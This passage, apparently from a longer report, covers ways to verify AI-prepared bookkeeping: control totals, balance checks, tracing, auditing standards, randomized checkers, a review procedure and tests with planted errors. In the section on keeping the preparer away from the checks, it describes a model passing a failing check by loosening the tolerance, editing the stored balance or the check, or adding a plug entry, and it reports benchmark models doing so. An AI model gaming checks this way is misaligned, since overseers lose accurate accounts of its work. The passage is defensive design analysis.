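In accounting work, many answers also change from one attempt to the next. Claude Fable 5 succeeded in some but not all of its eight attempts on about 18% of the APEX-Accounting tasks, so comparing enough attempts would have revealed a problem. Repetition can also reveal a problem on tasks that a model never gets right, if its wrong answers differ.

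Disagreement between two answers is useful even when nobody knows which is right. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 control system for the wing's slats and flaps that ran two separate programs and disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. In a Swedish railway system, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed. An accounting system could hold an entry if two answers differed, until someone had looked at the records.

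A majority vote discards some of these warnings. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, including about 90% of those the majority got wrong. A reviewer who checked every dissenting answer would therefore have had a chance to correct most of the majority's errors. But the reviewer might have had to check a large share of the questions, since at least one of 15 models will often disagree.

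A company can also vary the question slightly, for example by asking about a statement and its opposite separately. Gorbett and colleagues tested models this way, asking whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. A model that says yes to both must be wrong about one, and a program can detect this without being given the correct answer. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this method caught between 30% and 78% of the false statements that two models had both accepted. For the rest, at least one model had also rejected the true opposite, so its answers were consistent but wrong. A model that consistently treats refunds as spending would also pass this kind of test.

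## Which checks reach the result by another route?

A checker can work out the month's spending from the bank statement without adding up any payments. The company started with 10,000.00, received 4,200.00 from a customer and ended with 9,265.10, so it must have spent 4,934.90 net of refunds. This check doesn't use the individual payments, so it isn't affected if the preparer dropped or misread one.

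Each independent check tests one relationship between figures, so it misses any error that leaves that relationship intact. Which checks a company uses therefore depends on which errors it wants to catch.

### Row counts and control totals

A control total is a sum or count that someone records before processing and compares with the same sum or count afterwards. For the bank statement, the company could record six transactions, 5,249.90 going out and 4,515.00 coming in. After the model posts the transactions to the ledger, a program counts and adds up the ledger entries.

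If the model dropped the software payment, the program finds five entries and 5,160.00 going out. If the model recorded the refund as a payment, there are still six entries, but 5,564.90 goes out and only 4,200.00 comes in. A row count alone would miss this error, any wrong amount, and a dropped row if the model posted another row twice.

The totals need to come from the bank's own file or the original statement. If the conversion software has already lost one of six rows, a program that counts rows in the converted text will find five before processing and five afterwards, so the check will miss the loss.

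### Debits and credits

Software can also reject any journal entry whose debits and credits differ. Suppose the model debits an expense account by 1,260.00 but credits the bank account by 1,620.00. The 360.00 difference reveals the error. But if the model misreads the payment as 1,620.00 and posts that amount to both accounts, the entry balances. An entry can also balance if it is invented, uses the wrong account, or reverses the debit and credit. A missing entry still leaves total debits equal to total credits.

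Figueroa, Grundmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluating Financial Literacy of Large Language Models through Domain Specific Languages* how many wrong entries can get past such a rule. They used Beancount, an accounting program that keeps its books as plain text. It reports an error if the amounts in an entry don't add up to zero, or if the entry names an account that isn't in the books. The researchers gave five small open models balance sheets from large companies such as Airbus and SAP. Each model had to propose transactions that would change a measure of the company's ability to pay its short-term debts, then write them as Beancount entries.

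An expert reviewed 300 of the results. In 120 of them there was no entry, because two models that specialise in code never wrote one. The other three models wrote 180 entries:

| Result | Entries |
|---|---:|
| Rejected: unknown account | 53 |
| Rejected: doesn't balance | 70 |
| Accepted but wrong | 32 |
| Accepted and correct | 25 |

Beancount caught 123 of the 155 wrong entries, or 79%, but more than half of the entries it accepted were wrong. In one of these, Llama 3 described a company that raised 700 euros by selling its long-term liabilities. A company can't sell money it owes, and the entry records a new loan, since it increases both cash and debt by 700 euros. The researchers also showed GPT-4o ten of the nonsensical transactions the models had proposed, and it failed to recognise what was wrong with any of them.

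These models are several generations old. Current ones probably write far fewer unbalanced entries, so the rule may catch a smaller share of their errors. In *Crypto Accounting Bench*, newer models nearly always put amounts on the correct side but often chose the wrong account. Beancount would accept such an entry as long as the account existed.

### Opening balance plus movements

The balance check adds every movement in the ledger's bank account to the opening bank balance and compares the result with the statement's closing balance of 9,265.10.

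| Error in the ledger | Calculated balance | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software payment dropped | 9,355.00 | 89.90 |
| Refund recorded as a payment | 8,635.10 | 630.00 |
| Supplier payment read as 1,620.00 | 8,905.10 | 360.00 |

The size of the difference can help a reviewer find the error. The 89.90 difference is the amount of the missing row. The 630.00 difference is twice the refund, because the ledger shows 315.00 going out when it came in. The 360.00 difference doesn't match any row or twice any row, but it is divisible by 9, which suggests swapped digits.

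Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of 9. In 1,260, the 2 stands for 200 and the 6 for 60. After the swap they stand for 20 and 600, so the number rises by 9 × 10 × (6 − 2) = 360. The same holds for amounts with cents if the reviewer counts the difference in cents. A difference divisible by 9 doesn't prove that digits were swapped, because about one in nine whole numbers is divisible by 9. The 630.00 is divisible by 9, for example, although nobody swapped any digits.

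The balance check misses several kinds of error:

- The model records the supplier payment in the wrong expense account. The same amount still leaves the bank.
- The model reads the supplier payment as 1,620.00 and the wages as 2,040.00 instead of 2,400.00. One payment is 360.00 too high and the other 360.00 too low, so the closing balance is right.
- The model copies every row correctly but ignores the refund in its report and gives spending as 5,249.90. The ledger is right, and the check never looks at the report.

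Checking that a balance sheet balances does not catch a plug entry, which someone adds to force the totals to match. ICAEW's checklist tells reviewers to make sure the sheet balances without one. It also says that a forecast's built-in checks should work in every period, because a check that works in the first year may not cover later ones. Fixed rules can test only the figures they cover, which is why Panda's 15 rules found about half of the seeded errors.

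### Matching and tracing

A checker can also compare the ledger row by row with a record from outside the company, such as a bank or supplier statement. This catches the two misread payments that cancelled each other out, because the bank statement lists no payment of 1,620.00 or 2,040.00.

The direction of the comparison determines which errors it finds. Tracing each ledger entry to its source document finds invented entries, such as the 270.10 of "other income" that hid two mistakes in the earlier plug example. Tracing each source document to its ledger entry finds omissions, such as the missing software payment. A checker who starts only from the ledger can't find that payment, because it has no entry there.

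Auditors follow the same logic. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025), the UK edition of the international standard on audit evidence (ISA 500), uses debts to suppliers as an example. An auditor can test the debts in a company's books to find out whether they are overstated, but checking whether they are understated requires other evidence, such as unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and payments made after the period ended.

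Tracing entries to documents can miss an error if one document supports two entries. In AccountingBench, models explained differences with unrelated transactions, including old ones of the right size. These transactions have real documents, so a search by amount alone would find a match. The checker also has to compare the date and the other party, and mark each document as used once it has matched an entry.

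An outside record may also lack information that the checker needs. A bank statement shows that the company paid a supplier 1,260.00, but not whether the payment was for stationery or a repair. The checker needs the invoice to find that out.

### Estimates, inverse calculations and changed inputs

An estimate uses other data to predict roughly what a figure should be. If the company has two employees who each earn 1,200.00 a month, wages should be about 2,400.00. A program that flags differences above 5% would flag 2,040.00 but accept 2,450.00. Estimates therefore miss small errors, and they can raise false alarms when the business changes. But they can reveal omissions that don't show up in bank records. If electricity usually costs 200.00 a month and the March ledger shows none, the company may have forgotten to accrue the bill.

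An inverse calculation starts from the reported answer and works back to a known figure. If spending was 5,249.90, the company should have ended the month with 10,000.00 + 4,200.00 − 5,249.90 = 8,950.10. The statement shows 315.00 more, which is the amount of the refund the model ignored. All five wrong answers from the first section fail this test, including the invented 5,120.00, which is off by 185.10.

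But checking the answer by another route doesn't help if both routes depend on the same misunderstanding. If the checker also mistakes the refund for income, it starts from receipts of 4,515.00 and gets 5,249.90, the same wrong answer as the preparer.

Undoing the preparer's own steps isn't enough either. In the shopping-centre example, two models multiplied the $62.1 million price by 0.90 and valued the fund's stake at $55.9 million. Dividing 55.9 by 0.90 gives 62.1 again, so this check misses the error. A better test is to add debt and equity, which together should equal the price. The models' answer implies $62.1 million of equity. Adding about $39.7 million of debt gives $101.8 million, which is more than the $62.1 million price.

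A checker can also change an input and see whether the output changes as predicted. If the refund rises by 10.00, for example, spending should fall by 10.00. The checker needs to know how refunds should affect total spending, but not the correct total.

Some predictions require no accounting knowledge. Changing the order of the rows should leave the total the same, and doubling every amount should double it. These tests are weaker, because a procedure that ignores refunds passes both. Its answer stays at 5,249.90 when the rows are reordered and rises to 10,499.80 when the amounts are doubled. Changing inputs works best when a spreadsheet formula or program produced the figure, because it will repeat the same steps exactly, whereas a model that redoes the work may make a different mistake or none.

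### Six errors and four checks

The table gives the differences that four of these checks would show on the bank statement, assuming the report uses the amounts in the ledger.

| Error | Row count | Balance check | Row-by-row match with the bank | Working back from reported spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software payment dropped | Caught | 89.90 | Caught | 89.90 |
| Refund recorded as a payment | Missed | 630.00 | Caught | 630.00 |
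| Supplier payment read as 1,620.00 | Missed | 360.00 | Caught | 360.00 |
| Two misread payments that cancel | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Report ignores the refund | Missed | Missed | Missed | 315.00 |
| Supplier payment in the wrong expense account | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A row-by-row match and an inverse calculation together catch the first five errors. The row count and balance check are quick and need less data, but they would catch nothing more here. Requiring debits to equal credits would miss all six errors if the model posted the same amount to both sides of every entry. None of these checks would find the payment in the wrong account, because that error doesn't change any amount they compare.

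### What auditing standards require

Auditors have long distinguished between checking a calculation, repeating a procedure and asking an outsider. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence for listed companies, defines all three in almost the same terms as the FRC.

Recalculation means checking that the arithmetic is right. If it were the only check, the answer 5,564.90 would pass, because the five amounts behind it add up to that total.

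Reperformance means the auditor independently carries out a procedure or control that the company's staff originally performed. "Independently" describes who does the work, and the steps can be the same, so reperformance is close to a repeat check. It can show that someone skipped a step, but if the company's written procedure leaves out refunds, an auditor who follows it will leave them out too.

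In a confirmation, a third party writes directly to the auditor. The bank might confirm the closing balance, or the supplier might confirm the refund. Because the reply doesn't pass through the company's systems, software that lost a row or a model that misread an amount can't affect it.

Under both standards, evidence from outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from within it, provided the source knows the facts. Original documents are also more reliable than digitised copies, whose reliability depends on the controls over the conversion. A bank statement processed by character-recognition software is therefore weaker evidence than the bank's own file. When a company gives an auditor electronic information that it received from outside, the PCAOB requires the auditor to test whether the company has modified the information, or to test the controls that protect it.

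The standards also support the earlier argument against relying on repetition, because ten models that read the same faulty text only provide more evidence of the same type. According to the PCAOB, more evidence of the same type "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence". The FRC says only that it may not compensate, but adds that consistent evidence from different sources, or of different kinds, ordinarily gives more assurance than each item would on its own.

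Asking staff questions is not enough by itself under either standard, and asking a model whether its work is right is probably no better. Ian Schnoor, who heads the Financial Modeling Institute, told ICAEW that he asked an AI tool to check a workbook and it missed the file's links to other files. The tool replied, "How did I miss that?" when Schnoor pointed out the links.

These standards govern audits rather than everyday bookkeeping, and they don't measure how many errors each procedure finds. In August 2026, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, or IAASB (2026), proposed revising the international version with a new definition of audit evidence and stronger requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. The proposal uses general principles rather than rules for particular technologies, and it is open for comment until 15 December 2026. IAASB's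 *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final standards. The board has also published the first of four guides to quality management for AI tools in audits, according to *International News* (2026) from ISCA, Singapore's institute of chartered accountants.

### Why checking can take less work than redoing

Computer scientists have studied when a program can check an answer with less work than it takes to produce one. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) defines a checker that tests a program's output for one particular input, without proving that the program is right for every input. The checker must accept the output if the program is correct, and must detect a wrong output with high probability.

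Blum and Kannan generally also require the checker to use much less computing time than the program, not counting the time spent running the program itself. This is mainly to ensure that the checker works differently, since a checker that solved the whole problem again could contain the same mistake. For example, a checker can verify a sorted list of payments without sorting anything. It goes through the list once to see that no amount is smaller than the one before, and then confirms that the list contains the same payments as the original.

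A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s checks matrix multiplication by another route. The University of Washington's *CSE525* course notes describe it as one of the first published uses of randomness in algorithms. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying matrices calculates many totals at once. Suppose two branches of a company order paper and folders, and the company wants to know what each order would cost from each of two suppliers.

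| | Paper | Folders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Boxes ordered by branch 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Boxes ordered by branch 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Price per box from supplier X | 10 | 5 |
| Price per box from supplier Y | 12 | 7 |

A preparer reports these costs:

| | Supplier X | Supplier Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| Branch 1 | 40 | 50 |
| Branch 2 | 30 | 48 |

The last figure is wrong. It should be 1 × 12 + 4 × 7 = 40. To test the table, the checker randomly decides whether to include each supplier. If it includes both, it adds their prices, which gives 22 for paper and 12 for folders. The combined cost should then be 3 × 22 + 2 × 12 = 90 for branch 1 and 1 × 22 + 4 × 12 = 70 for branch 2. The reported costs add up to 90 and 78, so the checker rejects the table.

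In matrix notation, A holds the quantities, B the prices and C the reported costs. *Randomness in Computing* (Raskhodnikova, 2022) describes a check that picks a random vector r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. The vector has a 1 for each supplier the checker includes and a 0 for each one left out. A correct table always passes, but the wrong table above fails whenever the checker includes supplier Y, which happens half of the time.

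Each test has at least a one-half chance of catching a wrong table. Once the checker has decided which of the other columns to include, including a wrong cell's column changes the difference between the two sides for that cell's row. The two sides therefore can't agree both with the column and without it, so at least one of the two choices exposes the error. If each test uses new random choices, the probability that a wrong table passes k tests is at most 1 in 2ᵏ, or 1 in 1,024 for ten tests.

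For two-by-two matrices, the test takes 12 multiplications, while redoing the work takes only 8. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the usual method takes a billion multiplications, while each test takes about three million. Even the fastest known method for multiplying large matrices takes more steps than the test as matrices grow.

The random choice also helps catch errors that cancel out. If the preparer had reported 38 and 32 for branch 2 instead of 30 and 40, the row would still add up to 70. A checker that always included both suppliers would accept these figures, just as the balance check accepts the two misread payments. A random choice includes only one of the two suppliers half of the time, and the checker then finds the error.

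Few bookkeeping tasks are large matrix products, but checkers can use a related method on formulas, which *Freivalds Trick and Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* (Chandra and Michael, 2019) presents as a generalisation of Freivalds's test. To check whether two formulas are equivalent, a program puts the same random numbers into both and compares the results. Suppose the preparer's formula adds up the payments but doesn't subtract refunds, as the correct formula does. In a month without refunds, both give the same total, so comparing totals wouldn't reveal the mistake. If the program instead picks a random refund from a million possible values, the chance that they agree is at most one in a million. However, the checker needs a correct formula for comparison.

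Good checks can also be difficult to design. *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?* (2004) says that for most problems, designing one takes ingenuity and knowledge of the field, and that the checker itself can contain errors. In accounting, for example, Panda's longer list of rules flagged every correct statement.

### Rules and a calculator at a bank

*LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues) describes a system from the Canadian bank BMO that combines a language model with a calculator. It checks documents from mortgage applications, such as payslips, tax forms and bank statements, against rules that the bank's experts wrote. One rule, the balance check, is that the closing balance should equal the opening balance plus deposits minus withdrawals.

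For a rule like this, the model finds the stated total and writes a formula for what the total should be, and an ordinary program calculates the result. A second model then checks whether the formula fits the rule. If it doesn't, the system writes a new one, up to two more times.

The researchers tested the system on about 1,000 scanned documents. To measure what the arithmetic part contributed, they also ran it without that part, leaving the model to do the calculations itself. The table shows how often the answer did not exactly match the correct one.

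| Type of rule | Full system | Without the arithmetic part |
|---|---:|---:|
| Finding information | 1% | 1% |
| Applying conditions | 3% | 3% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 28% | 29% |
| Checking arithmetic | 5% | 10% |
| Checking arithmetic with extra conditions, such as rounding | 7% | 56% |

Without the arithmetic part, failures doubled on the ordinary arithmetic checks and rose eightfold on those with extra conditions, but barely changed on the other rules. Because the researchers removed the calculator and the second model together, the results don't show how much each contributed. Both tests used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have replaced. A stronger model might need less help with arithmetic.

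A calculator can't detect wrong inputs. Shu and colleagues illustrate this with a payslip whose deductions add up to 7,733.44 but whose stated total is 7,633.44. A model that changes one deduction from 660.50 to 560.50 gets 7,633.44 and reports that the payslip is correct. The calculator would confirm the sum. To catch this, a checker has to trace each input back to the payslip, which lists no deduction of 560.50.

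In another of their examples, the model treats a subtotal as an extra payment and adds a negative adjustment that it should subtract. It calculates gross pay of 3,365.32 instead of 1,625.00 and wrongly flags a correct payslip. The checker has made a procedural error, though its arithmetic is again right.

The quality of the text also mattered. Replacing the structured text of each document with the original image raised failures on the most complicated arithmetic rules from 7% to 66%, even with the calculator still in use.

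### Judgements that have no shortcut

Checks like these work because a correct answer has to satisfy an equation that is easy to test. No such equation determines whether a company should capitalise a cost (record it as an asset) or expense it. That depends on what the company bought, what its contracts allow and which accounting rules apply.

Balances can't establish whether an entry is correct. For example, the law firm from *APEX-Accounting* had recorded $23,500.00 in recoverable attorneys' bills as an expense when they should have been an asset.

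| Where the bills appear | As recorded | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Account 1300 (asset) | $0.00 | $23,500.00 |
| Account 5000 (expense) | $23,500.00 | $0.00 |
| Total debits | $23,500.00 | $23,500.00 |

Total debits are the same either way, so they still equal the credits, and the firm paid the attorneys the same amount. But the recorded version understates both the firm's assets and its profit before tax by $23,500.00.

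Benchek and colleagues report that Muse Spark 1.1 relied on the match between the two zero balances and on three other figures that matched: $29,400.00 in the account that holds clients' money, $47,587.09 in the firm's case-management software and $45,000.00 from a legal settlement. These four checks were no better evidence than one, because none of them tested whether the attorneys' bills were in the right account.

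A checker who traced from the source, starting with the attorneys' invoices, would have come closer. The checker would have found the bills in account 5000 and had to ask whether they belonged there. But the amounts and dates would all have matched, and the checker could have answered that question only by reading the document that allowed the firm to recover the cost. The model never opened that document.

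Because the bills carried the client's case number, a program could give a reviewer a short list of possible errors by finding every bill in an expense account that has such a number. Some of those bills may be ordinary expenses. Rerunning the task without the document about recovering costs could indicate whether the preparer used that document, but not whether the preparer applied it correctly.

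To decide whether the company should capitalise the bills, a checker has to read the agreement and apply the accounting rule, as the preparer should have done. It can work from the original documents rather than the preparer's summary, and without seeing the preparer's reasoning. But it may still misread the agreement in the same way, so the company may want an accountant to decide on large or unusual costs.

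## How should a full checking procedure be assembled and tested?

No single check catches every kind of error, so a company needs several in a fixed order. The procedure below starts with exact checks that are easy to run and leaves the questions no program can settle to people. It is based on how the individual checks work. There seem to be no published trials of the whole sequence, so a company that adopts it should also test it.

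### A monthly reconciliation, step by step

Before the model starts, a program reads the bank's own file and records the control totals, which are the number of transactions, the money going out and coming in, and the opening and closing balances. An accountant also writes down what the report should measure, such as "payments in the month less supplier refunds", and how large a difference is acceptable, because this limit is easier to set honestly before anyone has seen a difference. For a bank account, it should be 0.00.

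The model then drafts entries without posting them to the ledger yet. It cites a file and row for each figure and also gives the formula for each calculated figure. If it can't find a record, it leaves the figure blank and names what is missing. If it can't explain a bank item, it assigns the item to a suspense account.

Next, a program opens every reference and compares its amount, sign, scale, date and other party with the draft. It checks that no document supports two entries, recalculates the formulas and compares the control totals. It also checks that debits equal credits, that the opening balance plus movements equals the closing balance, and that the reported spending is consistent with both balances. If an entry fails, or the program can't read its source, the entry goes to a person instead of the ledger. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*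 (2026), a theoretical framework, recommends a similar rule called "fail-closed routing".

A checker, either a second model or an accountant, answers the questions that no equation can settle. It receives the original documents and a specific question, but not the preparer's reasoning. For the law firm's $23,500.00 in attorneys' bills, the question could be: "Does this agreement let the firm recover these fees from the client? Quote the clause, or answer 'not stated'." A program can then compare the answer with the account that the preparer chose. Asking the checker to "find the error in this entry" would be worse, because the auditor models in *Audit Without Verification* often accepted a false claim that the work contained a defect. A fixed rule should select the documents, such as every agreement with the same case number. The model that made the mistake with the law firm's fees never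 opened the agreement, so a checker that received only the preparer's files wouldn't have seen it either.

Finally, a person decides the large or unusual judgements, clears the suspense account, and investigates any disagreement or unexplained difference. Ghani, an accounting manager at the telecoms company Ooredoo Qatar, recommends in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA that people review both the transactions the software couldn't match and those it matched with high confidence. The person should therefore also review a random sample of entries that passed every check.

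| Error | First check likely to catch it |
|---|---|
| Invented figure | Opening its source reference |
| Old or unrelated transaction used to explain a difference | Comparing date and other party, and allowing each document only one use |
| Swapped digits, lost minus sign or wrong scale | Comparing the figure with the referenced cell |
| Row lost before the model received the text | Control totals from the bank's own file |
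| Row dropped by the model | Row count and control totals |
| Refund posted as a payment | Separate totals for money in and money out |
| Report ignores the refund | Working back from the reported spending |
| Figure from the wrong month | Comparing the date of the source with the period of the report |
| Plug entry | Opening its source reference |
| Missing accrual | Estimate from earlier months |
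| Cost in the wrong account | Specific question to the checker, then a person |

The checks near the bottom of the table are less reliable. A program can prove that a bank row is missing, but an estimate can only suggest that an electricity bill is missing, and two careful accountants can disagree about which account to use.

### Keeping the preparer away from the checks

Suppose the model drops the software payment from the first section's bank statement, so the ledger gives a closing balance of 9,355.00 and the balance check fails by 89.90. The model could find the missing row, but if it has permission to change everything, it can also pass the check in other ways:

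| What the preparer changes | Balance check | Software payment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fails by 89.90 | Missing |
| The tolerance, from 0.00 to 100.00 | Passes | Missing |
| The stored closing balance, from 9,265.10 to 9,355.00 | Passes | Missing |
| The check itself, so that it skips this account | Passes | Missing |
| The ledger, by adding a plug of 89.90 | Passes | Missing |
| The ledger, by posting the missing row | Passes | Recorded |

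The company can use ordinary access rights to stop the preparer from changing the tolerance, the stored balance or the check. The preparer's login should only be able to read the bank file and write draft entries. The checks should run under a different login, on a fresh copy of the bank file, after the preparer has finished. Only a named person should be able to change the tolerance, and the system should log the reason for each change.

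Access rights can't prevent the plug, because the preparer has to be able to write entries. An instruction may not prevent it either, since the models in AccountingBench ignored one. The procedure relies on source references to catch a plug, so it must check them even when the balances agree.

For the same reason, a company shouldn't judge the preparer only by its pass rate. Suppose two models each reconcile 100 accounts, eight of which are missing a record. One model adds eight plugs and passes all 100 balance checks. The other passes 92 and reports eight open differences. The first model has the higher pass rate, although the second did the job properly. If the company uses the pass rate to choose models, adjust instructions or train, it will tend to get more plugs. It should also measure accuracy on a random sample of entries, and count a correctly described open difference as a success.

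Retries need similar care, because in Nandula's test they turned some failed answers into wrong answers that passed. The system should keep the first answer and be more likely to send an entry to a person if it passed only on a retry.

The procedure can't catch mistakes in work that never goes through it. David Wood, a professor at Brigham Young University, predicts in Accounting Today's *Humans* that most mistakes will come from "shadow AI", tools that people use without telling anyone. This is only a forecast, but it is a good reason to make the ledger reject entries that haven't gone through the procedure.

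### How well people review the work

The last step depends on a person noticing what the programs missed. In *Human + AI in Accounting* (2026), Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. The software in the study suggested how to classify transactions and gave confidence scores for its suggestions. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, accountants tended to follow the software even on uncertain transactions, where it suggested diverging categories. More experienced accountants seemed more likely to step in when the software's confidence was low. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that junior staff more often accepted suggestions the software had flagged as uncertain.

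The same study also found that accountants who used AI closed the month 7.5 days sooner and spread transactions over 12% more ledger accounts. Using more accounts makes the books more detailed but not necessarily more accurate, because the count includes accounts used by mistake. A small pilot experiment provides better evidence on accuracy. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes an earlier version of the paper, reports that participants randomly given AI help classified accounts faster and more accurately than those without it. People can therefore accept some wrong suggestions and still do better overall.

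Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gave 813 finance and human-resources managers 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. The finance managers reviewed budgets, and the others reviewed job descriptions. Managers who were told that an AI tool had written the drafts caught about 41% of the errors, and about 70% of their flags were right. The short time probably explains some of the misses, but these were experienced people who review documents as part of their job. The paper is a preliminary draft and combines results from the two professions.

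Telling managers that an "AI employee" or a human employee had written the same drafts made no detectable difference overall. But managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts caught about 37% of errors when the label was "AI tool". When it was "AI employee", they caught 7 percentage points fewer and assigned less of the responsibility to themselves. Wiles and colleagues recommend naming a person who answers for each agent's work.

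Managers in the experiment's comparison group were also poor at judging when they needed a second review. When a second review cost nothing, 98% asked for one. When they lost money for asking unnecessarily, 45% asked, and their choice correctly reflected whether they had missed most of the errors only 58% of the time, which is not much better than chance. A company should therefore base its rules for a second review on features of the entry, such as its size or type, instead of relying on reviewers to say when they need help.

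People may defer to a machine even when they can easily see that it is wrong. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI. A list showed which answers were correct, so teachers could work out that the right mark was 8, or in other cases 2. When the mark was too low, the teachers' corrected marks were still off by an average of 1.4 points if the wrong mark was attributed to a colleague, and 1.6 points if it was attributed to an AI. The researchers used a regression to estimate the difference at 22%, though the raw averages differ by only about 14%. When the mark was too high, the attribution made no significant difference. Marking isn't bookkeeping, but both groups of teachers left a large part of an obvious error uncorrected.

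One remedy is to have reviewers reach their own answer before they see the model's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the usual arrangement, in which a person accepts or rejects the AI's recommendation, and found that combining independent judgements was more accurate. In the procedure above, an accountant would answer the question about the agreement before learning which account the preparer chose. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a similar protocol but has no evidence yet that it helps people. The paper also warns that writing down an early estimate may make a misconception harder to correct, and that verification may become "performative".

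A warning may also help, and it is easy to give. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been told that the AI could be wrong later reported noticing errors, compared with 82% of the others. But reviewers can also be too suspicious. Gies Business (2026), the business school of the University of Illinois, describes research in which auditors who felt that their AI skills were inadequate discounted good advice because it drew on AI. The company should therefore include some correct entries among those reviewers see, and measure how often reviewers reject them.

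### Errors that reached readers

Surveys suggest that review often fails in practice. The software company Workiva polled 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives, in May 2026. In its *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), 26% of the executives said internal audits had found AI errors that had reached the board or people outside the company. Yet 84% were at least somewhat confident in AI output that no person had reviewed.

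The 26% is a share of executives, so it doesn't show how many reports or figures were wrong, or what kind of errors they contained. It also leaves out errors that no audit found. Workiva sells software for tracing figures to their sources, so it has an interest in the result, but other surveys show a similar gap between confidence and experience. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* cites one by the audit firm Schellman, in which 74% of AI governance professionals thought they could pass an AI compliance audit, while 65% reported an AI incident or near miss in the past two years. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) describes another, in which more than six in ten financial services professionals believed that an AI-generated error had reached a client. Its headline goes further than the survey, which didn't count firms with a confirmed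 error.

A simple check could have caught a contradiction in a 44-page report on loyalty-scheme fraud that EY's Canadian member firm published in late 2025. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that the report used the same number in two incompatible ways. The executive summary valued the whole loyalty-points market at US$200 billion and stated that 30–50% of points go unused, but page 10 gave US$200 billion as the value of the unused points alone.

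| If US$200 billion is | Whole market | Unused points |
|---|---:|---:|
| The whole market | $200 billion | $60–100 billion |
| The unused points | $400–667 billion | $200 billion |

Ghani argues that an analytical review, which tests whether figures are plausible in relation to each other, would have exposed the error. The arithmetic supports this, since unused points can't be worth as much as the whole market if at least half of all points are used. But the comparison shows only that the two statements conflict. A reviewer has to check the sources to find out which, if either, is right.

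GPTZero found that the Forbes article cited for one figure and the McKinsey report cited for the other didn't exist. The McKinsey reference had appeared six months earlier in a blog post, next to a nearly identical claim about unused points, so a reviewer who searched the web for "$200 billion" would have found apparent support. A source reference has to lead to the original record, not to another page that repeats the number.

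GPTZero, which sells a tool for detecting such references, concluded from the text that AI had written much of the report. Information Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors* says that EY Canada withdrew the report and said it was reviewing how it came to be published. A model that drafts the commentary in an annual report could make the same mistake, though EY's report wasn't a set of accounts.

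### Testing the procedure with planted errors

A company can measure how well its procedure catches errors by planting some in a copy of its records. It should plant them at different stages of the work. To test the control totals, the tester deletes a row from the converted bank statement before the model receives it. To test the later checks, the tester changes the finished draft, for example by moving a cost to another account. The test set also needs records without errors, including unusual but correct ones, such as a refund or two genuine payments of the same amount on the same day. The people who build the checks shouldn't see the test set, or they may fit the checks to it.

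Suppose the tester plants 50 errors of each of four types and adds 200 clean records:

| Type of error | Caught (of 50) | Recall, 95% interval | Clean records wrongly flagged for this reason (of 200) | False alarm rate, 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Invented figure | 50 | 93–100% | 0 | 0–1.9% |
| Copying error | 48 | 87–99% | 2 | 0.3–3.6% |
| Refund handled wrongly | 45 | 79–96% | 4 | 0.8–5.0% |
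| Wrong account | 20 | 28–54% | 24 | 8.2–17.2% |

The intervals show how much the results could owe to the luck of the sample. They come from Wilson's formula, in which p is the observed share, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

limits = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If the procedure catches 45 of 50 errors, p is 0.9 and the limits are 78.6% and 95.7%, so it could miss about one error in five or fewer than one in twenty. If it caught 180 of 200, the observed recall would be the same but the interval would narrow to 85–93%.

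The procedure caught 163 of the 200 errors, or 82%, but this figure depends on the mix of errors the tester chose. If 70% of the company's real errors are wrong accounts and the other types make up 10% each, the same procedure would catch about 57% of them. Results by type are therefore more useful than the total, and they show which check to improve.

Seeded errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, for example if they contain stray decimals like those in Panda's test. The tester should copy the format of real records, reuse the company's past mistakes, and include some errors that affect several records consistently, as a misunderstood rule would.

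To estimate how many natural errors remain, the company can take a random sample of entries that passed every check and have an accountant trace each one to the original documents. If 300 entries contain no error, the error rate among passed entries is below about 1% with 95% confidence. At an error rate of exactly 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct entries would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If the accountant finds one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

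This calculation assumes that the accountant catches every error. If the accountant caught only 41%, as the managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment did, finding none in 300 would show only that the error rate is below about 2.4%. An accountant with the documents and enough time should do better, and the company can test this by planting a few errors in the sample too. Someone has to list the planted errors and remove them all before the month closes.

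The sample must also be random. If the accountant picks entries that look suspicious, the test may find more errors but can't be used to estimate the overall error rate. The result applies only to the model, instructions and documents tested. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends periodic retesting on labelled data. A company should also retest when it changes the model or a bank changes the layout of its statements.

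### Which figures are worth checking

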